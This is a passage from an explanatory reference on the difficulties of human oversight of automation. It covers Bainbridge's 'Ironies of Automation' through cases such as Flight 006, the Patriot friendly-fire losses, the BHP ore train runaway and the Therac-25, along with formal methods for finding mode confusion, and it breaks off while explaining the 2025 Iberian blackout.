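The wheel corresponds to the valve in the tank, and the bank angle to the water level. The captain was not holding the wheel and did not normally look at it when scanning the instruments. The airspeed was falling, and at 10:14:50 the captain, who was watching it, disconnected the autopilot to lower the nose faster. The aircraft rolled over and fell more than 10,000 feet in 33 seconds. The pilots were in cloud and thought their attitude indicators, which show bank and pitch, had failed. They regained control at about 9,500 feet, after they could see the horizon. Two people were seriously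 injured, and the aircraft landed in San Francisco with large pieces of its tail missing.

The NTSB concluded that the autopilot had "effectively masked" the approaching loss of control. It also blamed the captain for relying on the autopilot and failing to monitor the instruments. The captain had been trained to use the rudder and disconnect the autopilot after an engine failure. The crew had more than three minutes to respond. Other crews had dealt with trouble in the same engine on two earlier flights.

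Both findings are reasonable, but they apply to different parts of the event. Until 10:13:58, only the wheel and the airspeed gave any sign of trouble; the bank angle did not. Masking explains why the captain had so little warning up to then. For the next 52 seconds, the attitude indicator, right beside the airspeed indicator, showed a steepening bank, and the captain's preoccupation with the airspeed explains much of what happened in that time.

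### The tasks that designers leave

Two years before Flight 006, Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, published *Ironies of Automation*, a five-page general account of why people struggle to take over from automation. According to Strauch's 2017 review, which reuses the title, scholars had cited the paper about 1,800 times by November 2016, more than three times as often as a well-known 1980 paper on cockpit automation by Wiener and Curry.

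Bainbridge starts with designers who regard operators as unreliable and try to remove them. The designers automate the tasks they can specify and leave the rest to the operators. These remaining tasks were not chosen to suit a person or to fit together. Operators must also deal with the designers' mistakes.

Hawley, Mares and Giammanco (2005), in *The Human Side of Automation*, a US Army report on air defence, describe two problems with the work that automation leaves to the operator. There may be too much or too little of it for a person, or it may be so disconnected that the operator cannot form a useful model of the process from it. They consider the second problem harder to notice.

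An airline crash near Columbus, Ohio, in 1994 illustrates the risk. The aircraft's autopilot could follow a precise path down to the runway, but the pilot had to control the speed by hand. Strauch recounts that the captain had failed two flight examinations involving instrument approaches, passing each on the second attempt. The captain usually let the autopilot fly such approaches, and for at least 90 days had flown in weather clear enough to see outside. It was snowing on the night of the crash. The autopilot held the path accurately, but the captain concentrated on the path and let the speed fall until the aircraft stalled. Automation had compensated for a weak pilot much as the controller compensated for the leak, so the weakness was hard to see on ordinary flights.

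### Skills that fade

Operators who take over have to control the process by hand. Bainbridge cites studies in which experienced operators moved a process to a new level smoothly and with few actions, while beginners made it swing back and forth around the target. The experienced operators were mainly better at judging how large a correction to make and when. These abilities fade without practice, so someone who has spent years monitoring may perform like a beginner. They then also have to work out whether a swing in the readings comes from the fault or from their own corrections. And since operators usually take over when something is wrong, they need more skill than usual.

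Operators also find knowledge harder to recall when they rarely use it, and they learn it properly only by acting and seeing the results. Bainbridge suspected that the automated plants of 1983 were benefiting from the skills of operators who had once controlled plants by hand, and that their successors would never acquire those skills.

In one of Strauch's cases, an officer's corrections did produce the kind of swings Bainbridge described. In 2006 the captain and a senior officer of the cruise ship Crown Princess entered unsuitable settings into its automatic steering system, and the ship began to wander. They raised the limit on how sharply the ship could turn, which silenced the alarms but made the wandering worse, and then left the bridge. The second mate saw the turns growing, switched to manual steering and made them larger still. The ship heeled to 24 degrees, injuring 298 people.

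This is weak evidence that skills fade, although Strauch presents it as confirming Bainbridge. The account does not show that the second mate had once steered better. The mate also did not know about the settings that had caused the turns, which alone could explain much of the confusion.

In a more direct test in 2014, the psychologist Stephen Casner and colleagues had 16 airline pilots fly a Boeing 747 simulator with varying amounts of automation. The pilots' hand-flying and instrument-scanning skills had mostly held up, even among those who said they rarely practised. They had more trouble with the thinking that manual flight requires, such as keeping track of their position without a map display and recognising a failed instrument. This is consistent with a 1998 review in which the psychologist Winfred Arthur and colleagues examined 53 studies and found that people lose cognitive skills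 more readily than physical ones when they stop using them.

Bainbridge was therefore right that automation can erode skill, but the loss in diagnosis and planning seems more serious than the loss in handling. Sixteen pilots are a small sample, though, and airline pilots still do some flying by hand. Operators who have never run their plant manually may have little skill to retain.

### Knowing the current state

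A skilled operator may still not know what the process is doing today. Bainbridge reports that operators of manual plants sometimes arrived 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. Besides taking in the readings, they formed predictions and made decisions that they could use later, such as which temperature was drifting and what they meant to do about it.

People who only monitor have less reason to build this picture. If they must act quickly, they have only what they can gather in a few moments. The second mate of the Crown Princess was in this position after taking over the watch. The captain of Flight 006 had been back on duty for about two hours, but had no feel for how much control the autopilot was applying to keep the wings level. Experiments also suggest that people notice some faults sooner when they control a system than when they watch automation control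 it.

### Watching for rare events

Bainbridge argues that even a highly motivated person cannot watch a display effectively for more than about half an hour when very little happens on it. Operators therefore need an alarm to alert them to problems, but someone still has to notice if the alarm fails. Making operators write down readings does not solve the problem, because people can copy numbers without taking them in.

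The half-hour figure comes from work by the British psychologist Norman Mackworth in the 1940s. For two hours, volunteers watched a pointer move around a blank dial in small steps and reported the occasional double step. They missed about 16% of the double steps in the first half hour, about 26% in the second, and only slightly more after that. Even in the last half hour, they noticed more than 70%. A safety engineer could not accept such a miss rate, but the results do not show that attention collapses after 30 minutes. The task was also much more monotonous than most control room work, and its signals were much more frequent than serious faults.

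Later authors have nevertheless repeated the limit. Hawley and colleagues apply it to air defence crews, citing a 1982 book on vigilance. Strauch uses Flight 006 as an example of monitoring that deteriorates over many hours. The NTSB considered this explanation because the flight had lasted almost ten hours and it was after 2 a.m. in Taipei, but found that the captain had been alert to the situation as it developed. It concluded that the evidence did not support boredom or fatigue as a cause.

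Bainbridge also claims that operators stop checking automation that has worked well for a long time, and this claim fits the accidents better. Strauch describes two landings in which the pilots failed to notice a malfunction in the autothrottle, which controls engine power to hold a chosen speed. In New York in 1984, a DC-10 landed about 30 knots too fast and ran off the runway. Near Amsterdam in 2009, a Boeing 737 slowed from a target of 144 knots to 107 and crashed, killing nine people. The pilots had assumed that the equipment was controlling the speed. They had not spent half an hour watching an unchanging display, because a landing approach takes minutes and keeps pilots busy. The New York pilots had less excuse, because their autothrottle had already malfunctioned recently.

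### Checking a better decision-maker

The last part of Bainbridge's argument concerns computers that make decisions. A company installs such a computer because it can consider more factors than a person, more quickly and accurately. The company then asks a person to check the computer's decisions, which Bainbridge calls "an impossible task". The person cannot repeat the calculation in time, and can only judge whether the answer looks acceptable. But if the company automated the decision because human judgement is not good enough, that judgement is a poor basis for overruling the computer.

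Operators may be able to check the result of a superior system's decision without reproducing the decision. For example, someone who could never adjust a valve as well as a controller can still see that more water is entering a tank than leaving it. To be useful, the check has to use information that the computer did not rely on, and the operator needs time to make it.

### The time budget for a takeover

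For a takeover to succeed, the following must hold:

detect + diagnose + decide + transmit + act < time available

Detection is the time until the operator notices a problem, and diagnosis is the time needed to work out what it is. The operator then chooses a response, the command travels to the equipment, and the equipment or a worker carries it out. The time available runs from the start of the fault until a response can no longer prevent the damage.

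Suppose the pump that feeds the process fails if the level in the water tank drops a full metre. With the controller running, this happens about 66 minutes after the leak begins. The level alarm sounds at about 58 minutes, which leaves an operator who waits for it less than eight minutes, short of the ten or so that the alarm guidelines allow. An alarm on the inflow would leave about 56 minutes.

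Remote operation usually adds more delay to diagnosis and action than to transmission, because someone may have to travel to the site. Better displays or powered valves can shorten some of these steps, but they don't help much if detection has used up most of the available time.

A gentle fault can be more dangerous than an abrupt one because operators may not notice it within the fixed detection time that designers sometimes assume. In a 1992 letter about autopilot failures, the NTSB discussed an assumption that pilots would begin recovering the aircraft three seconds after recognising a malfunction. It worried that pilots might not notice a slow roll within the expected recognition time, and that the aircraft could reach a dangerous bank angle before they did.

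Bainbridge recommends matching the response to the speed of the failure. If shutting down is simple and cheap, the equipment should do it automatically. If the process can safely be left for several minutes, an operator can work out what is happening and shut it down manually. Failures that develop within a few seconds need a reliable automatic response, whatever it costs. If engineers cannot provide one and the consequences of failure would be unacceptable, Bainbridge says they should not build the process.

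Between these extremes, operators may be able to gain time with responses they have practised until they no longer need to think about them. This works only if the designers understand the possible failures well enough to cover them all. If operators cannot take all the necessary actions in time, the automation has to take some of them. An aircraft is a difficult case because nobody can switch it off in the air.

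The classification depends on both how fast the fault develops and when the operator finds out. The leak in the tank is a slow failure, but if it is hidden, the operator has only a few minutes to respond. On Flight 006, a problem had developed over more than three minutes, but once the captain disconnected the autopilot, there were only seconds to respond.

### Patriot crews in 2003

Patriot is a US Army system that tracks aircraft and missiles by radar and fires missiles to destroy them. An operator has to authorise each shot in semi-automatic mode, but in automatic mode the system fires unless an operator stops it.

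Hawley (2017), in *Patriot Wars*, traces Patriot's automatic mode to Safeguard, an American system from the 1970s designed to stop nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot works lower, where the sky is more crowded and objects are harder to identify. The Army initially told crews not to use automatic mode. But ballistic missiles arrive too quickly for a person to direct every step of an interception, and the Army came to rely on the mode after using it against Iraqi missiles in 1991. Hawley, an Army psychologist who had worked on Patriot since the late 1970s, warned against this reliance in an unpublished 1992 paper.

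During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot units fired on 11 targets. According to Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, nine were ballistic missiles and two were friendly aircraft. The attacks on the aircraft killed three airmen.

The first aircraft was a British Tornado. Patriot classified it as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar, and the crew were allowed to fire in self-defence. They had about a minute to decide. British investigators later judged that if the crew had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its path changed. But the Army had trained crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system.

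After the Tornado was lost, commanders left the system in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, so that they would have a chance to check before firing. Hawley describes how this arrangement failed. Radar interference produced a false track that looked like a ballistic missile, and an officer at battalion headquarters ordered a battery to bring its launchers to ready. The officer meant only to prepare for a possible shot, but because the battery was in automatic mode, it launched an interceptor once a launcher was ready. There was no missile to hit, and the interceptor found and destroyed a US Navy F/A-18 instead.

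The commanders had added a human decision, but the officer making it did not realise, or did not remember, that it was the decision to fire. An Army board recommended a reprimand because the officer had not stopped the engagement after launch. Hawley thought this was unfair and that hindsight had influenced the board's view of how clear the evidence had been.

These cases support Bainbridge's point about checking a computer's decisions. The crews had little independent information to question the classification with. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US Secretary of Defense, found that the electronic system for identifying friendly aircraft had performed very poorly. Links between the air defence systems were also weak, so a battery could be "very much alone".

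The task was harder still because friendly flights far outnumbered enemy missiles. The Defense Science Board counted about 41,000 flights by coalition aircraft and nine engagements of enemy missiles in 30 days. The two friendly aircraft shot down made up 18% of the 11 targets, but only about one for every 20,000 flights, a rate that could make the system seem very reliable. When almost all aircraft are friendly, even a very rare misclassification can account for a large share of the decisions to fire. A crew told to trust the system would have had to consider that possibility within a minute.

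Both crews saw a target that the system had misidentified and responded as they had been trained to. Unlike Mackworth's volunteers, they did not miss a signal, though Major General Michael Vane, who asked for a study of the losses, saw a lack of vigilance. He described their work as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley traces the losses to earlier decisions. Tests had shown that Patriot misclassified objects, but the developers had not fully corrected the problem and the crews' training did not cover it. The Army had also put inexperienced people in key positions.

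There is also some evidence that operators' skills fade. According to an Army briefing quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), Patriot officers had trained for 12 years mainly to fight ballistic missiles, and some of the skills needed to track aircraft "have atrophied". The decline was attributed in the briefing to the focus of their training, so this does not show that automation alone caused it.

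Adding more human control then took up the time available to respond. After the F/A-18 was lost, the US Air Force required Patriot units to get its authorisation before every shot. Hawley notes that ballistic missiles often arrive too soon for this to be practical, and says the rule in effect took Patriot out of the fight. No more ballistic missiles came, so the effects of the delay were never seen. The Army later taught crews to question the system's classifications, but similar mistakes still occurred in tests when events didn't follow the script.

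### Later assessments of the argument

Strauch, a former NTSB investigator, concludes that the problems Bainbridge identified remain unresolved and probably will as long as automation needs people to cover its failures. Strauch also reports that serious accidents have become less common. When Bainbridge's paper appeared, the United States often had two or three major airline accidents a year. As of 2017, its last fatal accident involving a commercial jet had been in 2013. Strauch credits improvements including better training, more reliable equipment, and automatic warnings when an aircraft is approaching high ground.

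Bainbridge's argument is compatible with this record because it predicts the kinds of accident that will remain after automation and does not imply that automation makes a system more dangerous overall. Hawley similarly says that specialists are good at predicting what kinds of error people will make with an automated system but very poor at predicting when or how often.

In *The ironies of 'human factors'*, Hollnagel and Dekker (2024) make the more fundamental criticism that the whole field treats people as unreliable machine parts whose variability has to be reduced by training, procedures, design or automation. Designers work from an imagined version of the job, which always differs from the real one, and workers adapt to make up the difference. In one study they cite, anaesthetists had to work out an elaborate set-up routine before each operation so that a new monitoring system would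 show changes in blood pressure quickly enough. The system would have been less useful to them if they had done only what its designers expected.

This corrects a one-sided reading of Bainbridge, in which operators appear mainly as people who forget, lose concentration and cannot keep up. Her account is closer to this one than that reading suggests, because she also thought that procedures could never cover every event. She found it ironic to train operators to follow instructions and then rely on their intelligence.

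Adaptation can prevent accidents or contribute to them, and Hollnagel and Dekker do not measure how often it does each. The shift lead at Marshall adapted by setting aside the ten-minute rule because the pipe seemed to need filling, and the pumps kept sending oil into the wetland.

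## When operators do not know the rules the machine follows

In the leaking tank and on Flight 006, the automation hid something that had gone wrong. Equipment can also surprise its operator when every part works as designed, for example when it switches to a different set of rules and the operator still expects it to follow the old ones.

A mode is a state of the automation in which it follows a particular set of rules. When a driver lifts a foot off the accelerator, a car keeps its speed if cruise control is on but slows down if it is off. Rushby (2002), in *Using model checking to help discover mode confusions and other automation surprises*, says that mode confusion arises when a system is in a different mode from the one its operator assumes.

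Rushby's example comes from a NASA study in which 22 airline crews flew two-hour missions in simulators. One crew had clearance to climb to 5,000 feet and stay there. The captain entered that height, which armed the altitude capture, the function that ends a climb at the chosen height. Just above 4,000 feet, the aircraft was close enough to its target for the autopilot to switch to a levelling-off mode, which disarmed the altitude capture. A tenth of a second later, the captain turned a wheel to increase the rate of climb. That put the autopilot back into a climbing mode, and with the capture disarmed, the aircraft would have kept climbing indefinitely.

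The only warning was that a small window on the panel had changed from "ALT" to blank. As the aircraft passed 5,000 feet, the captain said, "Oops, it didn't arm", and pressed the button that tells the autopilot to hold the current height. The aircraft levelled off at about 5,500 feet. The capture had armed, but the captain had then cancelled its effect by turning the wheel. Turning it a few seconds earlier would have changed only the speed of the climb.

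### Two brake systems on one train

A similar change of rules released the brakes of a loaded ore train in Western Australia on 5 November 2018. The train belonged to the mining company BHP and was travelling to Port Hedland with one driver on board, while controllers in Perth directed it. It weighed about 42,500 tonnes and was 2.86 km long, with 268 ore cars, two locomotives at the front and two in the middle. *Runaway and derailment of loaded ore train M02712* (2022), the investigation report by the Australian Transport Safety Bureau (ATSB), describes how the brakes worked.

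On a conventional train, a pipe of compressed air runs from end to end. The driver brakes by letting air out of the pipe. When the pressure drops, a valve on each car applies that car's brakes using air stored on the car. The brakes are therefore fully on when the pipe is empty and off when it is full.

BHP added electronic braking to its trains between 2011 and 2015. A cable carries the driver's commands to a control unit on each car, so all the cars brake at once. The brake pipe stays full and keeps refilling the cars' air reservoirs. BHP kept the old valves so that it could run a train with either electronic or air braking. As a result, a full pipe released the brakes under air braking, but under electronic braking the brakes could be fully on while the pipe was full.

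Each control unit had a battery in case the cable failed. An American industry standard required the unit to save its battery by shutting down an hour after it lost both power from the cable and the signal from the lead locomotive. When a unit shut down, it stopped holding the brakes, and the air valve controlled them instead. If the pipe was still full, the valve released the brakes.

### The runaway

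At 3:38 a.m., as the train came down a slope at about 60 km/h, a cable connector near the front came apart. It was probably one of 12 connectors of a new type that BHP had started testing four days earlier, because faults in the old type kept stopping trains. The connector may have hung low enough to hit something at a level crossing, but the ATSB could not establish the cause. When the connection broke, the electronic system applied the emergency brakes, and by 3:40 the train had stopped near a place called Garden. The slope there was 1.5%, so gravity pulled the train downhill with a force equal to the weight of about 640 tonnes.

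The driver applied the locomotive brakes, reported the emergency to Perth, and set the controls that arm the train's rollaway protection. The controller calculated that every car needed its handbrake applied. At 3:53 the driver climbed down and began applying the handbrakes in the dark, along a steep bank of loose stone.

The driver had left the main brake handle at 39% braking, the setting used for the descent, and had not moved it to its emergency position. Moving it there would have emptied the brake pipe, and the air valves would have held the cars after the control units shut down.

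At 4:38, an hour after the connector parted, the control units behind the break shut down. The driver was still 20 to 30 cars from the end of the first 134, and heard air escaping from the brakes. About two minutes later the train rolled away. At the driver's pace, one person would have needed nearly two hours to apply all 268 handbrakes. A maintenance crew had arrived at 4:22 to help but started on the wrong train, an empty one on the next track. BHP staff told the ATSB that the crew could not have secured the right train in time either.

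The automatic protection system worked as designed. It requested the brakes when the train had moved more than half a metre, again when the train passed a red signal at about 80 km/h, and again when it exceeded the speed limit. These requests had no effect because, in electronic mode, the system could send them only through the electronic brakes. The cars in front of the break already had their brakes on, and those behind it could not receive the command. The protection system could not empty the pipe. Another safeguard, which stops a train if the driver does not respond to warnings, was inactive because the driver had secured the locomotive.

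The train reached 162 km/h, or 45 metres per second, on a line with a 60 km/h limit for loaded trains. Its kinetic energy at that speed was

½ × 42,500,000 kg × (45 m/s)² ≈ 43 billion joules, or 43 gigajoules

This is about seven times its energy at 60 km/h.

The controllers first expected the protection system to stop the train, and then expected the train to stop on an uphill stretch. It slowed there but did not stop, and sped up again on the next descent. The controllers told the drivers of other trains ahead to stop and move to a safe place. At about 5:20 they set the track switches at Turner South to send the runaway onto the neighbouring track, knowing it would derail at that speed. The front of the train reached the crossover about six minutes later at 144 km/h, having travelled 91 km with nobody on board. The derailment destroyed two locomotives, 245 ore cars and 2 km of track, but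 nobody was hurt.

### Who knew about the 60 minutes

The one-hour shutdown was in the published standard, and some BHP staff had known about it for 19 months. On 27 March 2017, another loaded train had lost its cable connection near Garden, though it did not roll away. The next day, maintenance staff disconnected a train's cable as a test and found that the brakes released when the batteries began to fail. The manufacturer then told them that control units behind a break would shut down after 60 minutes, while those in front would hold the brakes until their batteries ran out. The staff and the manufacturer agreed that drivers had to empty the brake pipe as well as apply handbrakes.

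BHP added this step to its operating instructions on 5 April 2017. A single sentence told drivers to move the brake handle to emergency, apply the locomotive brakes and apply the handbrakes. Only the first action was new, but the whole sentence was in red. The instruction did not give a reason for the change or mention the 60 minutes. It was the thirteenth instruction on brake emergencies in about three years, and BHP could not produce a risk assessment for it.

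The driver had signed for this instruction. BHP issued another version two days before the accident, and a supervisor went through it with a group of drivers, including this one, on the morning of 4 November. The driver remembered a discussion of when to declare an emergency, but nothing about the brake handle.

The driver had learned the step in some form, though. In a written test in August 2018, the driver correctly answered that the handle should be in "emergency" during a walking inspection if the monitor at the end of the train showed "off". Another question concerned a train that had stopped on a slope and was about to change to air braking. The driver correctly wrote that moving the handle would prevent a runaway.

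The same test also covered a fault in which the monitor still showed a pressure reading. In that case, drivers could rely on the locomotive brakes and the electronic interlock, which keeps the emergency brakes on until someone resets them. The interlock was not enough to secure a train after the fault in which the screen showed the word "off" instead of a number, and drivers had to tell the two faults apart by that difference.

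The driver told the ATSB they had expected the interlock to hold the train, with the rollaway protection as a backup. They said nobody had explained the 60-minute limit or why the handle mattered. They also thought taking more time to check would probably not have changed what they did. This is plausible, since a driver who believes two systems are holding the train has little reason to suspect a missing step.

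Other drivers had left out the same step. After the accident, BHP reviewed 14 similar faults that had taken more than an hour to fix. In nine of them, including the runaway, the driver had not moved the handle to emergency. Six of the nine happened where a train could have rolled away. The locomotives had recorded the handle's position each time, but nobody had checked the data systematically.

This makes individual carelessness an unlikely explanation, but it does not show what the other eight drivers believed. Some may have known why the step mattered and forgotten it. Drivers rarely needed the procedure, could not practise it, and did not have to carry a copy or confirm the steps with anyone. ATSB blamed both this reliance on memory and the poor explanation, and noted that the two are related because people remember procedures better when they understand the equipment. The driver was also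 working a sixth consecutive 12-hour night shift and was probably tired, but ATSB could not determine whether fatigue had contributed.

The controllers in Perth had also relied on the protection system without knowing its limits. Companies that modified the system's software had sent BHP a list of 13 safety conditions to assess, some of which could lead to a train moving unintentionally. The companies raised these conditions in 2013 and again during work in 2015 and 2016, but BHP could not show that it had reviewed them. In the ATSB's *Ore train runaway and derailment highlights the importance of change management* (2022), chief commissioner Angus Mitchell said that BHP had managed the integration of its new brakes one system at a time. Nobody had worked out how the electronic brakes, the air brakes and the protection system would behave together after a fault like this one.

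### Searching for disagreements

BHP's staff discovered the release by disconnecting a cable and waiting. Analysts can also look for such surprises before anyone builds the equipment, by comparing its rules with what an operator is likely to believe. Around 2000, Asaf Degani and Michael Heymann developed a formal method for this, and Rushby developed another.

The analyst first draws two state diagrams. One shows the states the machine can be in and the events that move it from one state to another. The other shows the states the operator believes the machine can be in, and how the operator expects the same events to change them. The analyst then combines the diagrams and follows both at once. If the machine is in state s, the operator believes it is in state t, and an event e occurs, the pair changes as follows:

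(s, t) → (f(s, e), g(t, e))

Here f is the machine's actual rule and g is the rule the operator expects. The analyst also specifies which pairs of machine and operator states agree. The search starts from the initial pair, tries every possible event, records each new pair, and repeats this from each new pair until it finds no more. With m machine states and n operator states, there are at most m × n pairs, so the search always ends. Whenever it reaches a pair that disagrees, it gives the sequence of events that led there.

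A type of program called a model checker can do this automatically. Rushby applied one to a simplified version of the autopilot in the NASA study. In the pilot's diagram, the capture stayed armed until the aircraft reached the chosen height or the pilot switched it off. The program took 0.24 seconds to find a sequence that broke this rule and had also occurred in the simulator: the pilot arms the capture, the aircraft gets close to the chosen height, and the pilot selects a rate of climb.

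Rushby then tested a repair that the safety researcher Nancy Leveson had proposed with Everett Palmer, who had reported the incident. Their design kept the capture armed until the aircraft reached the chosen height. The program found a new problem, in which the capture would disarm unexpectedly if the pilot set the autopilot to hold the current height during the climb. Rushby corrected this, and the program found another disagreement. If the pilot pressed the capture button again to cancel the capture while the aircraft was levelling off, the aircraft would continue to level off. After one more change, the program found no disagreements.

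The results show that a sensible repair can easily introduce a new surprise, and that a program can quickly find it. Rushby did not know whether this simplified model matched the real autopilot, so the results do not show that the aircraft had all of these problems.

The method can also test displays. Rushby added an event in which the pilot misremembers whether the capture is armed, and this produced many disagreements. He then added a light showing whether it was armed and assumed the pilot checked it before every action. The pilot could still be wrong between actions, but was never wrong about the result of an action. Degani and Heymann also studied what displays show operators, and Rushby cites their work on an autopilot whose pilots could not always predict the results of their actions.

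### Applying the method to the train

The table applies the same comparison to the ore train after the cable separated. It is an illustration made for this reference from the facts in the ATSB's report. It covers only the cars behind the break and leaves out the handbrakes.

| Time since the cable parted | Brake pipe | Actual state of the brakes | What the driver believes | Agree? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
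| Less than 60 minutes | Empty | On, held by both systems | On | Yes |
| Less than 60 minutes | Full | On, held by the control units | On | Yes |
| More than 60 minutes | Empty | On, held by the air valves | On | Yes |
| More than 60 minutes | Full | Off | On | **No** |

The search reaches the last row if the cable separates, the driver leaves the pipe full, and an hour passes. The analyst only has to foresee that the cable might separate, not the specific cause, such as a trial connector or a level crossing.

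The table also helps explain why drivers could keep a false belief for so long. For the first hour, the brakes hold whether or not the driver has emptied the pipe. BHP's audit began with 63 similar faults, and most of them seem to have taken less than an hour to fix. A driver who didn't empty the pipe during one of those shorter repairs would have seen the train stay where it was.

Adding the protection system reveals a second disagreement. After the brakes release, the train moves half a metre. The driver and the controllers expect this movement to reapply the brakes, but in the machine's diagram the train keeps rolling.

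BHP tried to reduce the mismatch between what drivers believed and how the train behaved by changing both. According to ATSB (2022), BHP developed software that gave the protection system access to every form of braking on the train, and was installing it across its locomotives. With this software, the brakes should come back on if the train moves, as the driver expects. BHP also rewrote the instruction to explain why the handle mattered, and required drivers to complete a form and confirm their actions with train control before leaving the cab.

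In practice, correcting the software is more reliable than correcting a driver's understanding of it, because the software can still stop the train if the driver forgets the step. In theory, either correction fully removes the mismatch between what the driver believes and what the machine does.

### What the Therac-25's operators could not know

The ore train's driver could have worked out the danger with a watch, the "off" reading and an explanation of the 60-minute limit. Sometimes the display gives operators too little information to work out the danger, even if they understand the machine well.

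The Therac-25 was a computer-controlled machine for treating cancer with radiation. Between June 1985 and January 1987 it gave six people massive overdoses, some of them fatal. Its operators worked at a console outside the treatment room to avoid exposure. During one of the accidents, in Texas in 1986, the camera in the room was unplugged and the intercom was broken, so the operator could not see or hear the patient.

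The machine had an X-ray mode and an electron mode, and the X-ray mode needed a much stronger beam. In two of the accidents, the operator entered the wrong mode and corrected it so quickly that the software did not register the change. Moses and Shamo explain in *A Knowledge-based Treatment of Human-Automation Systems* (2013) that the screen showed the corrected values while the machine delivered treatment based on the original ones.

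They use a formal definition of knowledge, in which an operator knows a fact only if it is true in every situation that would give the operator the same information. They compare two cases in which the operator edits the treatment, sees a ready indication on the screen, and starts the machine. The machine has processed the edit in only one of these cases, but the screen looks the same in both, so the operator cannot know that the machine is ready to give the correct treatment. The same difficulty arose in the observability test, where two conditions of the petrol tank gave the same reading.

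Moses and Shamo require an operator's knowledge to be sound, meaning that everything the operator concludes is true, and adequate, meaning that the operator can recognise every unacceptable state. They prove that the Therac-25's design made it impossible to meet both requirements. The screen looked normal in both cases, so an operator who took it to mean that all was well would be wrong in the second, and one who took it as a sign of trouble would be wrong in the first. They conclude that the machine had to change so that it reported being ready only after it had processed the edits.

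This proof depends on what counts as the operator's information. The outline of the model includes what the screen shows about data entry and readiness, but not how fast the operator typed. Since the fault occurred only after quick edits, an operator who knew about it could have been suspicious after making one, or avoided it by working slowly. The manufacturer's temporary remedy was to tell hospitals to disable the key operators used to go back and edit. But before anyone had identified the fault, operators had no reason to treat their typing speed as a warning.

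### What the search can miss

Formal analysis can only find disagreements within the behaviour that the analyst has modelled. Bolton, Bass and Siminiceanu describe it in *Using Formal Verification to Evaluate Human-Automation Interaction* as proving whether a suitably scaled model of a system has certain properties. If the train's diagram had left out the 60-minute shutdown, every pair would have agreed, and the search would have found no problem. BHP's staff might well have drawn it that way before March 2017, because they do not seem to have recognised the importance of the shutdown until then, even though the standard described it.

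Rushby argues that leaving out detail is often acceptable when the aim is to find problems. His autopilot model, for example, does not require the aircraft to approach a height before reaching it. This omission lets the modeled aircraft do things that a real one cannot, which may produce false alarms but will not hide a real disagreement. Leaving out the train's timer could hide one, because it would remove something that the real train can do.

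The machine's diagram can also be wrong because the specification is unclear. Byrnes and Sturton (2019), in *Finding Safety-Critical Causes of Mode Confusion Using Model Checking*, looked for two kinds of ambiguity. The first allows engineers to follow the same specification and build systems that behave differently, and they found 23 state changes with this problem. The second leaves the driver without clear information about the system's internal state, and 52 state changes failed at least one of their tests for it.

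The operator's diagram is harder to get right because nobody can observe a person's beliefs directly. Rushby suggests basing it on training materials and on what a reasonable operator would expect. A diagram made this way can expose a misleading design, but it does not predict what a particular person will remember in an emergency. A diagram based on the ore train driver's test answers in August would have included the step that the driver left out in November. Rushby acknowledges that the method does not cover cases where operators struggle to recall the right model or have too much to attend to.

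Gelman, Feigh and Rushby (2013), in *Example of a Complementary Use of Model Checking and Agent-Based Simulation*, tried to cover more by combining the exhaustive search with simulations of pilots and automation over time. A simulation can include more realistic detail, but it tests only the cases that someone chooses to run. With either method, someone still has to decide which events to include, which is part of hazard analysis. A model of the ore train's brakes could easily have included a broken cable, but it probably would not have included a maintenance crew applying the handbrakes on a different train.

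## When an event is outside what both automation and operators were prepared for

At 12:33 p.m. on 28 April 2025, the power grids of mainland Spain and Portugal collapsed in a way that neither their automatic defences nor their operators were prepared for, and more than 50 million people lost power. A panel of 49 experts investigated for ENTSO-E, the association of European grid companies. According to the panel's *Expert Panel Final Report 28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2026), it was Europe's most severe blackout in over 20 years and the first in which the problem was excessive voltage (overvoltage). The panel found no single root cause.

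### Voltage and reactive power

Voltage is the electrical pressure that drives current through a wire. Spain's main transmission lines have a nominal voltage of 400 kilovolts (kV). Too much voltage can damage equipment, so power plants have relays that disconnect the plant from the grid when the voltage passes a limit.

European grids use alternating current, in which voltage and current each complete 50 cycles a second. When the two rise and fall together, energy flows one way, from generator to customer. Engineers call this flow active power and measure it in megawatts (MW). Coils and capacitors shift the current's timing relative to the voltage, so some energy flows into their magnetic or electric fields and back out in every cycle. Reactive power, measured in megavars (Mvar), is the size of this back-and-forth flow. It does no useful work for customers, but it affects the voltage. By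 convention, equipment that behaves like a coil absorbs reactive power, which lowers the voltage nearby, and equipment that behaves like a capacitor produces it, which raises the voltage.

A long transmission line both produces and absorbs reactive power. The wires and the ground act as a capacitor, which produces reactive power whenever the line is live. The current creates a magnetic field, which absorbs reactive power in proportion to the square of the current. Halving the current therefore cuts absorption to a quarter, while production hardly changes. This is why voltages tend to rise when lines carry little power.

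A grid company can lower the voltage by connecting shunt reactors, which are large coils between the line and the ground. Each is either on or off, and Spain's operators switched most of theirs by hand. Conventional power stations can make finer corrections. Their automatic regulators typically respond within a few hundred milliseconds, according to *The Iberian Blackout* (Albustami and Taha, 2025).

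### How damping the oscillations raised the voltage

Generators across continental Europe turn in step, and the lines between them behave a little like springs. Groups of generators can swing against each other, which makes power flows and voltages oscillate. Damping is the tendency of these swings to die out.

In *Blackout in the Spanish Peninsular Electrical System the 28th of April 2025* (2025), Spain's grid company, Red Eléctrica, describes how its control room responded to two oscillations in the Iberian grid. The first began at 12:03 p.m., at 0.63 cycles per second. It lasted almost five minutes and pulled the voltage down to as little as 375 kV in places. A slower one, at 0.2 cycles per second, followed at 12:19. Operators responded with measures the Spanish and French grid companies had agreed in advance. They connected more lines, cut exports to France by 1,300 MW in total, and set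 a direct-current link between the countries to carry a constant 1,000 MW. They also disconnected shunt reactors because the voltage was low.

The oscillations stopped, but these measures raised the voltage in several ways. The newly connected lines, 11 of them according to *Effect of Transmission Line Switching on Damping of Interarea Modes* (2026), produced reactive power. Lower exports reduced the current in the existing lines, so they absorbed less reactive power. To reduce exports, some plants had to generate less, and Red Eléctrica chose the cheapest offers, which came mainly from solar plants in the south. Power from there crosses many lines on its way to France, so cutting it reduced the load on all of them.

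The solar plants also absorbed less reactive power as their output fell. Spanish rules had most renewable plants run at a fixed power factor, which is the cosine of the angle φ between the cycles of voltage and current. This ties a plant's reactive power, Q, to its active power, P:

Q = P tan φ

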